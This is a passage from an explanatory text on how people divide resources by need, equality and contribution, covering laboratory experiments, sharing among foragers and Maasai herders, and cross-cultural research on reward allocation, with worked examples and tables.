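Experimenters can remove this uncertainty by assigning needs themselves. In *The impact of need on distributive decisions*, Kittel, Neuhofer and Schwaninger (2020) gave each member of a small group a threshold, the amount they had to obtain, and varied the thresholds within the group. Many people adjusted their divisions to meet others' thresholds, but they did so less often as the thresholds rose, with a sharp drop above the equal share. For example, if an equal division gives everyone 8 points, people are noticeably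 less willing to meet a need for 9 than a need for 7.

Kittel and colleagues conclude that people weigh the needs of others against both self-interest and equality. Meeting a need requires a departure from equality only when the need exceeds the equal share, because someone else must then accept less than an equal share. This may also be why so few people were willing to leave Jones with only two grapefruit.

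Participants must know about a need to respond to it. *More Satisfaction, Less Equality* reviews evidence that people share more when they learn that a recipient is poor or lacks food or water, and that they often divide by need when needs are clear to everyone. Most needs outside the laboratory are much less clear than a threshold on a screen, and the person asking may exaggerate while the person giving may prefer not to find out.

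*Winter is coming* describes a study of different kinds of need, in which participants divided firewood between two people who had both helped to supply it. When the two had the same kind of need and had contributed the same amount, participants split the logs about equally. Since participants did not simply favour one person, any unequal division in the other cases would probably be a response to need or contribution.

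### Choosing a minimum without knowing one's place

Someone who doesn't know whether she will be rich or poor cannot choose a rule to suit her own position. John Harsanyi argued that a person with an equal chance of being anyone would choose the rule that maximises average welfare, while John Rawls thought she would choose the one that makes the worst-off position as good as possible.

The political scientists Norman Frohlich and Joe Oppenheimer had groups of students in the United States, Canada and Poland discuss rules for distributing income and try to agree on one. Group members then drew their income classes at random and received money accordingly. The groups could choose to maximise the average income, maximise the lowest income, maximise the average while guaranteeing a minimum, or maximise the average while limiting the gap between top and bottom. In all three countries, most groups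 chose the highest average with a guaranteed minimum, and hardly any chose to maximise the lowest income.

Three invented schemes show how these rules differ. Incomes are in thousands of dollars a year, and each class is equally likely.

| Scheme | Top | Middle | Bottom | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 24 | 8 | 24 |
| B | 32 | 22 | 12 | 22 |
| C | 22 | 19 | 16 | 19 |

Maximising the average selects A, and maximising the lowest income selects C. Maximising the average with a guaranteed minimum of 10 selects B. Compared with A, B raises the lowest income from 8 to 12 and lowers the average by only 2.

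The students' preference for a minimum does not clearly show that they thought need was a matter of justice. A selfish person who feared ending up at the bottom would also want a minimum, as insurance. A minimum is also a natural compromise between group members who want the highest average and those who want to protect the poorest. Still, the close agreement between groups in Poland and North America is striking.

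### Need that people bring on themselves

Some accounts of need, including *From fair predictions to just decisions?*, hold that a person's claim doesn't depend on whether she is responsible for her shortfall. Many people disagree. If Farah used 40 litres washing her car this morning, they might count only 40 of the 80 litres she is short. Dividing the lorry's 60 litres in proportion to the remaining claims would then give her about 22 litres and Eli 27, even though she still has less water than he does.

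Judgements about who deserves help are similar across much of Europe. The sociologist Wim van Oorschot compared survey answers from many European countries and found nearly the same order of concern everywhere. People were most concerned about the elderly, then the sick and disabled, then the unemployed, and least about immigrants. Responsibility explains part of this order, since nobody is to blame for growing old. It explains less well why immigrants come last, so people probably also consider who belongs to their group.

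People in different countries can apply the same standard of responsibility and still support very different amounts of welfare. Lene Aarøe and Michael Bang Petersen asked Danes and Americans about a man receiving welfare payments. When respondents knew nothing else about him, Danes supported helping him more than Americans did. Some respondents learned that he had always worked until he was injured, and others that he was healthy but had never held a regular job and didn't want one. With either description, the difference between the countries largely disappeared. Danes and Americans seem to have disagreed mainly about what a typical recipient is like.

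People within the same country also disagree about what causes poverty. In older American surveys, people with lower incomes and less schooling were more likely to blame circumstances such as low wages, and the same pattern appeared in India. Two people who both give less weight to self-inflicted need can therefore disagree about whether a poor person should get a larger share.

Most of this evidence comes from questions about poverty and welfare payments, so it does not show that people would discount a need for water or emergency food as readily as a need for income.

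### How high the minimum should be

People who accept a guaranteed minimum without naming the amount have agreed on little, because the amount determines which of the schemes above they would choose. With a minimum of 8, they would choose scheme A, which has the highest average. With a minimum of 12 they would choose B, and with 16 they would choose C, which someone who cares only about the worst-off would also choose. In Frohlich and Oppenheimer's experiments, groups that chose a minimum also had to name the amount.

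The vitamin problem and the laboratory thresholds both show that people become less willing to meet a need as doing so takes more from others. A low minimum is therefore likely to have wider support than a high one. Survival sets a fairly definite lower limit, since people everywhere need similar amounts of food and water. Above that, a decent life may include a school uniform in one place and an internet connection in another, so people who accept the same principle may set different minimums in different societies.

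Self-interest probably widens the disagreement. In the four-country experiment, the Europeans, who stood to lose from division according to need, gave need less weight than the Africans, who stood to gain. People who would pay for a minimum may likewise want it set lower than people who expect to rely on it.

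## Sharing by demand and by need among foragers and herders

Among foragers, people who are short of food usually ask someone who has some, because no office sets a minimum or collects contributions. Peterson (1993), in *Demand Sharing*, pointed out that foragers praise generosity but often share only in response to a demand. People ask out of need, but according to Peterson they also make demands to find out whether a relationship still holds or to remind a relative of what he owes them.

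Among the Hadza of northern Tanzania, a hunter who kills a large animal can expect everyone in camp to claim some of the meat, and he has little say over who gets how much. People also ask each other for tobacco, beads and arrows. Someone who refuses gets pestered and may become known as stingy, which is unpleasant in a camp of about thirty people who can all see what the others are eating. Having nothing to give is easier than refusing. Hadza often eat while out foraging, and Frank Marlowe, who ran the bargaining games there, saw people slip small amounts of food into camp unnoticed, which they could not do with a large animal.

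James Woodburn, who studied the Hadza from the late 1950s, linked such habits to how people make a living. In what he called immediate-return societies, people eat most of their food soon after they get it. In delayed-return societies, they put work into fields, herds or stores, and need secure claims to the yield. P2P Foundation's *Immediate Return vs. Delayed Return Societies* gives the Yaka of central Africa as an example of an immediate-return society. The Yaka share food with everyone present on the day they get it, so nobody gains power by withholding it.

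### Cutting successful hunters down to size

In the 1960s, the anthropologist Richard Lee bought a huge ox as a Christmas present for the Ju/'hoansi of the Kalahari, then called the !Kung. For days, people told him it was a bag of bones and they would go hungry. They then feasted on it for two days. Lee later learned that they talk this way about any large kill. A young man who brings in a lot of meat may come to think of himself as a chief and everyone else as his servants, so they belittle the meat to keep him modest.

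Their ownership rules have a similar effect. The meat belongs to the owner of the arrow that first hit the animal, and men often hunt with borrowed arrows. The owner may be an old man or a woman who stayed in camp, and the owner has to divide the meat and listen to the complaints. The ridicule probably has more to do with prestige than with food supply, since women provided more of the group's food than men did, as Lee notes in *Politics, sexual and non-sexual, in an egalitarian society*.

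Anthropologists call such practices levelling mechanisms. Some of them work without anyone intending to level anything. *How Egalitarianism Comes from Conflict (And Why It Matters)* gives the example of nomads, who cannot accumulate many possessions and so have difficulty turning wealth into power. Hadza men also gamble for arrows and other goods. According to Woodburn, this keeps property circulating, although the winners have neither earned it nor needed it most.

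Christopher Boehm surveyed accounts of dozens of small societies and concluded that much levelling is deliberate. When someone tries to dominate a group, the others criticise, mock or ignore him. If that fails, they may move away from him or, in extreme cases, kill him. Boehm called this a reverse dominance hierarchy, because the ordinary members together dominate anyone who tries to lead them. Even people who don't value equality can have reason to take part, since someone who would like to be chief but is more likely to end up under one has good reason to prefer that there be no chief.

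### Why hunters give meat away

The main explanations of food sharing differ in whom they expect to receive the food.

| Explanation | Who should receive most | Why the holder gives |
|---|---|---|
| Risk pooling | Households that found nothing | They will help when his luck is bad |
| Reciprocity | People who have given to him | He keeps a useful exchange going |
| Tolerated taking | Whoever is nearby and wants it most | Refusing costs more than the food is worth to him |
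| Signalling | As large an audience as possible | He gains status, allies or mates |
| Kinship | Close relatives | They share his genes |

Insurance and reciprocity often go together, since a household can rely on others for help only if people who accept help also give it. Hadza men who hunt large game come home without any on about 29 days out of 30, so they have much to gain from pooling their catch.

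Tolerated taking can produce equal shares even if everyone is selfish. Suppose the first kilo of meat is worth 10 points to a household, the second 9, and so on down to 1 for the tenth. A hunter has ten kilos and his neighbour has none. The hunter's tenth kilo is worth 1 point to him but 10 to the neighbour, so the neighbour will press harder for it than the hunter will resist. This continues until each has five kilos. A sixth kilo would be worth 5 points to the neighbour, but the hunter's fifth is worth 6 to him, so he would defend it. A larger family would still be hungry after five kilos, so it would keep pressing for meat and end up with more. Someone who saw only the result might conclude that the camp believed in sharing equally or, in the case of the larger family, according to need.

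Studies of who receives food have found different patterns in different places. When the Aché of Paraguay lived in the forest, they distributed meat across the whole camp without favouring those who had given to them. After settling on reservations, they shared more with regular partners. Hiwi families in Venezuela also gave more to families that gave to them. *Hadza meat sharing* (2001) tested whether Hadza hunters share to insure themselves against bad luck and found that the data did not fit this explanation.

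Hawkes (1993), in *Why Hunter-Gatherers Work*, rejects the idea that the !Kung, Aché and Hadza share food as insurance. She suggests that hunters share large animals because they would lose more by refusing than by sharing. In her account, men hunt giraffes even when small game and honey would feed their families more reliably, partly because a hunter who feeds the camp gets favourable attention. Bird, Smith and Kushnick (2002) found further evidence against insurance among the Meriam of the Torres Strait, who fish, collect shellfish and hunt turtles. The size of a catch strongly predicted whether people shared it outside the household, but the riskiness of the hunt predicted this only weakly, and people who gave more did not reliably receive more.

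These negative results do not rule out reciprocity, because people may return a favour years later, or repay meat with childcare or political support. A study that records meals for a few months would miss such returns. Food is also worth more to a hungry household than to a full one, so even a fair exchange may not be equal by weight. Winterhalder, who reviewed the models, concluded that sharing has several causes, and that the mix varies with circumstances.

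### Giving and taking among the Agta

Records of who received food rarely show whether the holder offered it or gave in to a demand. Smith, Dyble and colleagues (2016) separated the two in *Camp stability predicts patterns of hunter–gatherer cooperation*, using two games played by 290 adults in 18 camps of the Agta, foragers in the Philippines. Players saw photographs of themselves and up to ten campmates. In the Sharing Game, they received tokens worth 125 grams of rice each and placed every token on their own photograph or someone else's. In the Taking Game, half of their campmates already had one token each and the other half had two, and players could move as many as they liked to their own photograph.

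Players kept 63 per cent of the rice in the Sharing Game and took 65 per cent in the Taking Game. The average amount kept ranged from 27 to 100 per cent across camps. In the Sharing Game, the odds of giving to a close relative were 3.8 times those of giving to an unrelated person, and players were also more likely to give to people who gave to them. In the Taking Game, neither kinship nor reciprocity made a difference. Players took mainly from people who had more and, to a lesser extent, from those who lived nearby.

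The odds of losing something were nearly 11 times higher for people with two tokens than for those with one. People with two would also lose tokens more often if taking were random, but a rough calculation suggests that random taking at the average rate would have made their odds only four or five times higher. Every token was worth the same to the taker, so pure self-interest doesn't explain why players preferred to take from people with two. They may have cared how evenly the others ended up, or may have followed the everyday habit of asking whoever has most.

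People gave more and took less in camps whose membership changed little between visits. Smith and colleagues argue that reciprocity depends on expecting to meet again, while demand sharing also works among people who come and go. Records of actual meals fit this argument. Membership was more stable on average in the three camps where households clearly returned each other's gifts than in three where they did not. But the researchers could measure stability in only 11 of the 18 camps, and the stable camps were also closer to town.

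Players in greater need kept more for themselves. Those without stored rice kept about 10 percentage points more than those who had some, and each dependent child added about 2 points. Science News' *The way hunter-gatherers share food shows how cooperation evolved* describes later research in which Agta players tended to give rice to the campmates who had been least generous themselves. Reciprocity would predict the opposite. The researchers interpreted the choice as giving to those in need, which makes sense to the extent that the least generous players had kept their rice because they were short of food at home.

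### Osotua

Maasai herders in Kenya and Tanzania have an explicit rule about need. *Osotua*, literally "umbilical cord", is a lasting bond between two people who may ask each other for livestock. A partner asks only when he is in need and only for as much as he needs, and the other gives if he can do so without endangering his own survival. Neither keeps an account of what was given. The Maasai call ordinary loans *esile*, or debt, and the borrower must repay them.

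Suppose two households each need 60 animals to live. After a bad year, one has 90 and the other 40. Under osotua, the second may ask the first for 20, which leaves them with 70 and 60. Equal division would give each 65. If the second household had only 20 animals left, it would need 40 more, but the first could spare only 30. Osotua therefore protects a minimum for both households and lets the better-off one keep any surplus the other doesn't need. If disease later kills another 15 of the second household's animals, it may ask again, whereas a lender still waiting for repayment might refuse.

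Athena Aktipis, Lee Cronk and colleagues simulated pairs of herds that grow and suffer random losses. Each herd began slightly above the minimum, and a herder who stayed below it for too long dropped out. Herds survived longer under osotua than without any transfers. They also outlasted herds that exchanged animals about as often but without regard to need, so the benefit came from giving at the right time. In later simulations, osotua also outperformed debt. The Maasai still use both, and the Human Generosity Project's *What are “Need-Based Transfers”?* suggests that debt suits needs that people can plan for. Neither arrangement helps much if a drought ruins every herd at once.

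*In need-based sharing, sharing is more important than need* added cheats to the model. Cheats who refused to help always did worse in the long run, and their loss grew with the number of partners. Those who asked without being in need lost little or nothing. Self-interest thus supports the duty to give better than the duty not to ask for too much. Cattle are hard to hide, which may help keep requests honest, since a partner can often see whether the asker is in need.

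Cronk tested how the idea of osotua affects play in a trust game, in which one player sends money to another, the experimenter multiplies it, and the second player decides how much to return. Maasai players who were told that it was an osotua game sent less, expected less back and returned less than those who were not. Neither player was in need, and an osotua partner shouldn't ask for or give more than the situation requires, so the smaller transfers needn't mean that osotua makes people less generous. American students who had only just learned about osotua also changed how they played when Cronk and Helen Wasielewski described the game in these terms.

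### Equal shares without a taste for equality

Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden (2025), in *Egalitarianism is not Equality*, argue that researchers have inferred too much from the relative equality of foragers. Societies that anthropologists call egalitarian are often unequal in physical condition, social ties, leadership, gender, age and knowledge, material wealth or land, and number of children. Stibbard-Hawkes and von Rueden propose calling a society egalitarian if its circumstances let most people secure their own food, status and autonomy. People can do this by demanding a share, building a reputation, mocking a braggart or moving to another camp. On this account, relative equality results from many people each acting for their own benefit.

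Smith, Stibbard-Hawkes and colleagues (2025), in *The 'I' in Egalitarianism*, tested the idea by asking 117 Hadza adults to divide food between themselves and an anonymous campmate. The Hadza had made low offers in earlier games, most of which only let players give, while this one also let them take. Participants chose in private how to divide twelve tokens, which stood for dried banana chips. A coin toss decided whether the participant started with eight and the campmate with four, or the reverse (Dolan 2026, *Self-interest, not spontaneous generosity, drives equality among Hadza hunter-gatherers*).

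Of those who started with more tokens than a campmate, 41 per cent gave some away and 30 per cent took more. Of those who started with fewer, 59 per cent took some. The most common choice overall was to leave the campmate nothing, which people did more than 21 per cent of the time, according to Washington State University's *Study tests notions of sharing among hunter-gatherers*. In Baylor University's *Hunter-Gatherer ‘Egalitarianism’ Is More Complicated Than We Thought*, Duncan Stibbard-Hawkes says the result was fairly equal only when people could take from someone else.

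Taking tokens when one starts with fewer is weak evidence of a wish for equality, because a selfish player would take them too. Stopping at six is stronger evidence, but Kristopher Smith and his co-authors report that many players took more than equality required. Average holdings can also mislead. If one player in four took everything and the other three left the tokens at four and eight, these players would average six tokens, although nobody had chosen an equal split.

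The experiment also conflicts with simple selfishness. Both groups could divide the same twelve tokens however they liked, so people who cared only about the final amounts, as selfish players and those in the Fehr–Schmidt model do, should have chosen the same division from either starting point. Instead, the starting point made a large difference. Some participants may have felt that the coin toss gave each person a claim to their tokens, or that it was not their place to interfere. Those with more exposure to schooling, wage work and national culture were somewhat more willing to let the campmate keep more, so contact with markets may teach people to respect others' property as well as to make larger offers.

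Privacy removed the pressure under which the Hadza normally share. The experiment therefore cannot show that their camps lack a norm of sharing, even though most participants did not choose equality when unobserved. Other Hadza research suggests that such norms exist. Coren Apicella found that people who moved between camps contributed about as much in a cooperation game as others in their new camp, which would be hard to explain if each person had a fixed level of generosity.

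*Are Humans Egalitarian?* concludes that humans have no general moral norm of equality, because each levelling mechanism reduces only a few kinds of inequality and people use it for reasons other than equality. This is a reasonable objection to a universal norm, but groups may still have narrower norms about meat or rank. Stibbard-Hawkes himself rejects the headline that forager egalitarianism is a myth. He told Dolan that Hadza food sharing does produce very equal results, although it involves much friction and grumbling.

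In *Egalitarianism is not uniform*, Meliou and Ramoglou accept the focus on process but object that favourable circumstances do not help everyone equally. Gender, age and other aspects of a person's position affect how well they can press a claim. If someone with few allies finds it harder to ask, demand sharing may leave her with less than her neighbours even when she needs more.

Demands also work better when onlookers think them justified. A Hadza man who keeps a whole carcass risks his reputation because others believe he ought to share it, whether or not they want some themselves. How they think he should divide it is harder to establish. Laws (2022), in *Egalitarianism*, notes that the people anthropologists study disagree among themselves about what being equal means. The Ju/'hoansi who mocked Lee's ox objected to anyone acting like a chief, which is a view about rank and is little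 evidence of how large they thought each portion should be. Osotua is clearer evidence for a need principle because the Maasai state the rule themselves, and under it they should stop giving before their herds are equal.

Observers cannot tell from equal portions in a forager camp which principle people hold, because households of similar size and appetite would get the same amount under equality, need or tolerated taking. They would learn more from seeing how the camp responds when a household that has just eaten well asks for as much meat as a hungry one.

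## How relationship and group membership change the rule

Maasai herders give cattle to an osotua partner in need but expect an ordinary borrower to repay them, so the rule depends on the relationship between the two herders. Several theorists have proposed that relationships determine the rule in general.

In 1975 Morton Deutsch suggested that people choose a rule that suits their shared aim. If they mainly want to produce something, they divide by contribution, which gives everyone a reason to produce more. If they mainly want to get on well, they divide equally. If they want to look after one another's welfare, they divide by need.

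The anthropologist Alan Fiske argued in the early 1990s that people everywhere build their relationships from four models. In communal sharing, members of a group treat what they have as common and take what they need. In authority ranking, people of higher rank get more or choose first. In equality matching, people keep shares, turns and favours even. In market pricing, they use ratios, such as an hourly wage. Fiske thought that every culture uses all four models, but that cultures differ in which people and goods they apply each one to.

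The philosopher David Miller distinguishes three relationships. A solidaristic community, such as a family, should divide by need. An instrumental association, such as a firm, should reward people according to what they contribute. Among citizens, the principle is equality, for example in voting and legal rights. Miller's theory concerns what justice requires, but he also draws on evidence about what people believe.

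Suppose Rosa, Sam and Tess earn a $1,000 bonus for a job. Rosa did 50 per cent of the work, Sam 30 and Tess 20, and Tess is behind with her rent. Tess gets $200 under equity, about $333 under equality, and the largest share under need.

| If the three are | Deutsch | Fiske | Miller |
|---|---|---|---|
| siblings | need if they aim to look after one another, equality if they aim to keep the peace | need under communal sharing, or most to the eldest under authority ranking | need |
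| workmates | equity if output matters most, equality if harmony does | equity under market pricing, or equal shares under equality matching | equity |
| strangers hired for a day | equity, since they have no friendship to protect | equity under market pricing | equity, although they remain equals as citizens |

Deutsch's and Fiske's theories can each explain several ways of dividing the siblings' money. A test of either theory must therefore establish what the siblings want from one another before they divide the money. Otherwise, a researcher who saw an equal split could infer from it that the siblings wanted to keep the peace, then count the split as support for Deutsch.

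### Tests of the link between aim and rule

Some experiments vary the situation and leave the aim to be inferred. Fisek and Hysom (2011), in *Situational determinants of reward allocation*, gave people vignettes about work groups that differed in size, in members' status and in the type of task. They argue that people mix equity and equality, and that equity gets more weight when the situation makes productivity, status and competence more relevant. One simple way to write such a mixture for Rosa's share is

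share = w · 500 + (1 − w) · 333

where *w* is the weight on equity. With a weight of 0.8 she gets about $467, and with 0.2 about $367. Two people who accept both rules could therefore differ by $100 because one sees a production team and the other a circle of friends.

The kind of reward also seems to affect which rule people prefer. Chen (1995), in *New Trends in Rewards Allocation Preferences*, surveyed employees of Chinese and American businesses about material rewards, such as pay, and socioemotional ones, such as friendly attention from a manager. The Americans wanted performance to determine material rewards but preferred to share socioemotional rewards equally. Deutsch would predict this if Americans associate pay with output and friendliness with good relations.

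Virginia Murphy-Berman, John Berman and their colleagues found that Indians favoured need more than Americans did when dividing a bonus. When they asked how a company should share out a pay cut, both groups protected needy employees more than deserving ones. A pay cut probably makes people think about whether employees can still pay their bills, so the result suggests that Indians and Americans both give priority to need when welfare is at stake.

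A study by Gerardo Marín counts against Deutsch's and Fiske's theories, which suggest that people shift towards equality or need among relatives. He asked Indonesians and Americans to judge people who divided a reward among strangers, friends or relatives, and both nationalities preferred equity to equality in all three relationships. However, the study did not include division by need, so it could not show whether participants would have favoured giving more to a relative who was short of money.

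### Chinese and American allocators

Much of the research on culture and reward starts from the distinction between individualism and collectivism. The Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede popularized it in 1980 by comparing average survey answers from many countries. In a collectivist society, people are supposed to put more weight on the groups they belong to, such as their family or firm, and on harmony within them. Psychologists call such a group an in-group and everyone outside it an out-group. If collectivists care more about harmony, Deutsch's hypothesis implies they should divide more equally, but only within the in-group.

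Kwok Leung and Michael Bond first tested whether Chinese and American participants judge contributions differently. In *How Chinese and Americans Reward Task-Related Contributions*, they described a student who either helped or hindered a group's class project. Chinese and Americans gave similar ratings of how much the student had contributed, and both rewarded the helpful student and punished the unhelpful one. A later difference in how they divided rewards was therefore unlikely to come from a general disagreement about what counts as useful work.

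In their 1984 study, Leung and Bond varied whether the partner belonged to the in-group and whether the participant had contributed more or less than the partner. *Justice for all?*, Morris and Leung's 1999 review of this research, reports that Chinese participants generally divided by contribution when the partner was an outsider, as Americans did. When the partner was in the in-group, Chinese participants who had contributed a lot divided the reward equally, while those who had contributed little divided it in proportion to contribution.

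The table shows what an allocator would keep of a $100 reward under four policies.

| Policy | Allocator did 70% of the work | Allocator did 30% of the work |
|---|---|---|
| Equity | $70 | $30 |
| Equality | $50 | $50 |
| Whichever of the two favours the partner | $50 | $30 |
| Whichever of the two favours the allocator | $70 | $50 |

With in-group partners, the Chinese participants followed whichever rule favoured the partner. They split the money equally when they had done most of the work, and in proportion to the work when they had done less. Someone who believed in equality would keep half the money, $50, in both cases. A researcher who studied only the first case would conclude that Chinese participants believe in equality, and one who studied only the second would conclude that they believe in equity.

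The participants' choices fit modesty (reluctance to claim credit) and generosity (wanting the partner to have more) better than a belief in equal shares. A modest or generous person may believe that she deserves $70 and still keep $50, just as someone may insist on paying for a friend's dinner while thinking it would be fair to split the bill. If both partners behave this way, they will disagree, with the one who did more proposing $50 each and the other proposing a $70 to $30 split. Having participants divide money between two other people would remove this problem, since they could not be modest about work they had not done.

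Hui, Triandis and Yee (1991) tried to separate the motives for departing from proportional shares by measuring egalitarianism, which meant moving towards equal shares, and generosity, which meant using whichever rule benefited the partner. Chinese and American participants imagined dividing a reward with either a friend or a colleague. The total was either fixed or unlimited, and when it was unlimited, giving the partner more didn't require keeping less.

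Hui and colleagues found that both Chinese and American participants tended to be more egalitarian when they had contributed more. The Chinese participants were more generous than the Americans, especially towards friends, and more egalitarian when the reward was unlimited. Controlling statistically for each person's collectivism reduced the difference in egalitarianism but not the difference in generosity.

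Collectivism may therefore explain some of the preference for equal shares, but it doesn't explain why the Chinese participants were more generous. Politeness or local expectations between friends might explain that. The money was hypothetical, so participants could also make a good impression by being generous without giving up any real money.

Modesty can also affect how people describe the facts. In *Cultural construction of success and epistemic motives moderate American-Chinese differences*, Leung, Kim and colleagues looked at cases where it was unclear how much a person had contributed to a group's success. Americans tended to reward themselves more than they deserved, and Chinese participants tended to reward the group more than it deserved, although the difference appeared only under certain conditions. Someone who modestly credits the group with most of the work can take a small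 share while applying the same equity rule as an American who credits himself.

### Collectivism in other countries

The pattern that Leung and Bond found in Chinese participants does not hold for collectivist societies in general. Morris and Leung cite a study that found no difference in how Japanese, Koreans and Americans divided rewards. In another, Koreans divided rewards more equally than both Japanese and Americans, who did not differ from each other. The Indonesians in Marín's study preferred equity even among relatives.

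The Chinese employees in Chen's study departed most clearly from the pattern. They preferred unequal distributions of both pay and socioemotional rewards, so they were less egalitarian than the Americans about socioemotional rewards. Chen describes them as economically oriented and attributes their preferences partly to the priorities of their organisations. The study was published in 1995, when China's market reforms were well under way. Morris and Leung add that a workplace draws attention to productivity, and that the allocator and the recipient may not have belonged to the same in-group. If so, Chen's results agree with Leung and Bond's finding that Chinese participants use equity with outsiders, but Morris and Leung offered this explanation after the results were known.

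Two meta-analyses reached different conclusions. *Hofstede's I-C Dimension as Predictive of Allocative Behaviors* (2000) supports the collectivist account, concluding that people in individualist countries prefer equity, while those in collectivist countries emphasise equality or need within the in-group and equity with outsiders.

Fischer and Smith (2003), in *Reward allocation and culture*, compared preferences for equity and equality across 14 countries and found that hierarchy, but not collectivism, significantly predicted them. In societies that accept larger differences in power, people preferred equity more strongly and thought better of allocators who used it. Societies with greater economic inequality also tended to divide rewards more unequally. The results also depended on whether the person dividing the reward received part of it, as one would expect if some apparent preferences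 for equality were really modesty.

Fischer and Smith's result is more informative about the cause because collectivist societies are often hierarchical as well. If attachment to the group leads people towards equal shares and respect for rank leads them towards unequal ones, the two influences could cancel out. But 14 countries are too few to separate them reliably. The result may also be weaker evidence about contribution than it seems, because when the only alternatives are equal and proportional shares, someone who thinks a senior employee should get more regardless of contribution will choose the unequal option and count as a supporter of equity.

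Most of the underlying studies were poorly suited to separating the possible causes of differences between countries. Among 60 empirical comparisons of fairness at work published up to 2014, nearly half covered only two countries, and almost three quarters included the United States. Only about one in five measured cultural values, and more than half used nationality as a stand-in. China and the United States differ in collectivism, hierarchy, income and political history, so any of these could explain a difference between them.

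It is not clear that Americans are less collectivist than East Asians. Yuki and Takemura (2014) discuss a meta-analysis by Daphna Oyserman and colleagues, in which North Americans scored high on collectivism as well as individualism. On some measures of collectivism, they scored higher than Japanese, about the same as Koreans and sometimes higher than Chinese. This may be partly because people tend to rate themselves against others in their own society. A Japanese employee who puts his group first may consider himself average if everyone around him does the same.

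More recent researchers have looked beyond the contrast between individualists and collectivists. Adamovic (2022) notes that organisations have struggled to introduce merit pay in different countries, and that earlier research failed to confirm that individualists prefer equity and collectivists equality. Adamovic therefore examined employees' personal values instead of inferring them from nationality. In *How Do Organizations Allocate Rewards?*, Fischer, Smith and colleagues (2007) compared the principles organisations used in countries including Germany, Brazil and the United States, and tried to explain the differences by features of both the organisation and the nation. They found that people were less supportive of allocating rewards by need where unemployment was high.

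This last finding, like Krishnan's, counts against Leung's explanation that Indians support division by need because of scarcity. High unemployment also threatens people's welfare, yet it went with less support for need, so scarcity alone does not determine which aim people consider most urgent. Perhaps employers under pressure concentrate on productivity, or perhaps people who fear for their jobs are less willing to give up pay for others.

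### Giving more to one's own group

Relationships can also affect how much people give when none of the three rules favours one recipient. In *Universalism*, Cappelen, Enke and Tungodden (2025) asked roughly 64,000 people in 60 countries to divide a hypothetical $1,000 between two other people. One was, for example, a relative, friend or neighbour, and the other was a random stranger from the same country. Respondents could not keep any of the money and were told that both recipients had the same standard of living.

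Neither recipient had contributed anything or was known to need more, so equality, equity and need gave no reason to depart from $500 each. Half of all decisions were indeed equal splits. On average, however, the person closer to the respondent got about 63 per cent. In Cappelen and colleagues' simplest model, a respondent who puts weights α on the two people's welfare gives the closer one

α(closer) / (α(closer) + α(stranger))

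of the money. A share of 63 per cent means that the closer person's welfare counts about 1.7 times as much as the stranger's.

People mostly thought this favouritism was right. When the interviewer asked what was morally right, the closer person's share was only 0.6 percentage points lower. Telling respondents to assume both recipients were equally good people made no significant difference either, so they were probably not rewarding relatives for being more deserving.

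The order of preference was similar nearly everywhere. In 55 of the 60 countries, respondents favoured family most, and in 42 they favoured friends second. They also favoured an unknown compatriot over someone from anywhere in the world, which fits Miller's view that citizenship is a relationship with claims of its own. The strength of the favouritism varied more. The more distant person received about 26 per cent in China, India and Israel and 46 per cent in Ethiopia. Even so, country accounted for only 8.4 per cent of the variation between respondents, although some of the rest must be error. (Cappelen and colleagues reversed the answers of about 7 per cent of respondents, who seemed to have misunderstood the question or whose answers interviewers seemed to have recorded backwards. The unreversed data gave similar results on these points.)

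Societies therefore agree more on whom to favour than on how much to favour them. If Rosa divides the bonus between her brother Sam and a stranger who did the same work, she may give Sam more even if she believes in equity. His larger share would not mean that she was dividing by need.

### Do cultures share one map?

The results so far allow for the possibility that people everywhere agree on which rule suits each kind of relationship, and disagree only about which kind they are in. An employer who pays by performance and one who pays by family size may both believe in equity among business partners and need among kin, but disagree about which relationship the firm resembles. If so, explaining how each side sees the relationship could resolve many disputes about fairness.

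Fiske's theory comes close to this idea, and Leung proposed a more specific version in 1997. Like Deutsch, he assumed that people choose a rule to serve an aim, but he added that the same relationship can suggest different aims in different cultures. Indians and Americans might both regard two people as colleagues, while Indians think first of their colleagues' welfare and Americans of the firm's output. They would then choose different rules for colleagues even though they agree on which rule serves which aim. A single map from relationships to rules does not allow people who classify a relationship the same way to divide differently.

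To test the shared map, researchers would have to ask people both how they see a relationship and how they would divide something within it. Suppose 80 per cent of people in country A see a workplace as a business arrangement and 20 per cent see it as a kind of family, while in country B the figures are 30 and 70 per cent. Suppose also that, in both countries, 90 per cent of those who see it as a business arrangement and 20 per cent of those who see it as a family would divide a bonus by contribution.

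| | Country A | Country B, same map | Country B, different map |
|---|---|---|---|
| See a business | 80% | 30% | 30% |
| Of these, choose equity | 90% | 90% | 60% |
| See a family | 20% | 70% | 70% |
| Of these, choose equity | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| Choose equity overall | 76% | 41% | 32% |

When people in the different countries agree about which rule suits a business and which suits a family, the countries still differ by 35 percentage points in their choice of rule. When they disagree about this, the gap is 44 points. Researchers cannot distinguish these cases with a survey that records only the choice of rule. Most research on collectivism has this weakness, and Morris and Leung say that Leung's own model still needs direct tests.

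The best indirect support comes from foreign joint ventures in China, which Leung and colleagues surveyed twice. Expatriate managers earned far more than local managers with similar responsibilities. In the first survey, local employees' job satisfaction depended on how their pay compared with that of other locals, and they did not think the expatriates' higher salaries were unjust. Local managers pointed out that the expatriates came from richer countries and contributed something special. Three years later, comparisons with expatriates did affect local employees' job satisfaction, and many more of them thought their pay was unfair.

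Principles of justice in Chinese culture are unlikely to have changed in three years. Leung and colleagues suggest that by then more locals had worked closely with expatriates and seen that the expatriates were not much more expert than they were. The local employees could have believed in equal pay for equal contributions all along, and changed only their views on what expatriates contributed and whether to compare themselves with them.

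Michael Morris, Joel Podolny and Sheira Ariel studied whom managers in one international organisation chose to help at work, and they also found that people can treat the same formal relationship differently. Americans favoured colleagues who had helped them before. Managers in Hong Kong helped powerful colleagues and those tied to them, Germans followed the organisation's formal structure, and Spaniards helped people in their network of friends. These choices resemble different models in Fiske's scheme, with rank important in Hong Kong and friendship in Spain. But the study examined the distribution of help, and it does not show that a Spaniard who saw the office as Americans do would have made the same choices as Americans.

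Disagreements over what counts as a contribution are harder to explain by the type of relationship. Greg Hundley and Jooyup Kim asked Americans and Koreans to judge the pay of managers who differed in performance, effort, seniority, education and family size. Performance mattered more to the Americans, while seniority, education and family size mattered more to the Koreans, even though both groups were judging managers' pay. The Koreans may have thought of a firm differently, as a place where long service shows loyalty, or they may have thought of it the same way but measured contribution differently.

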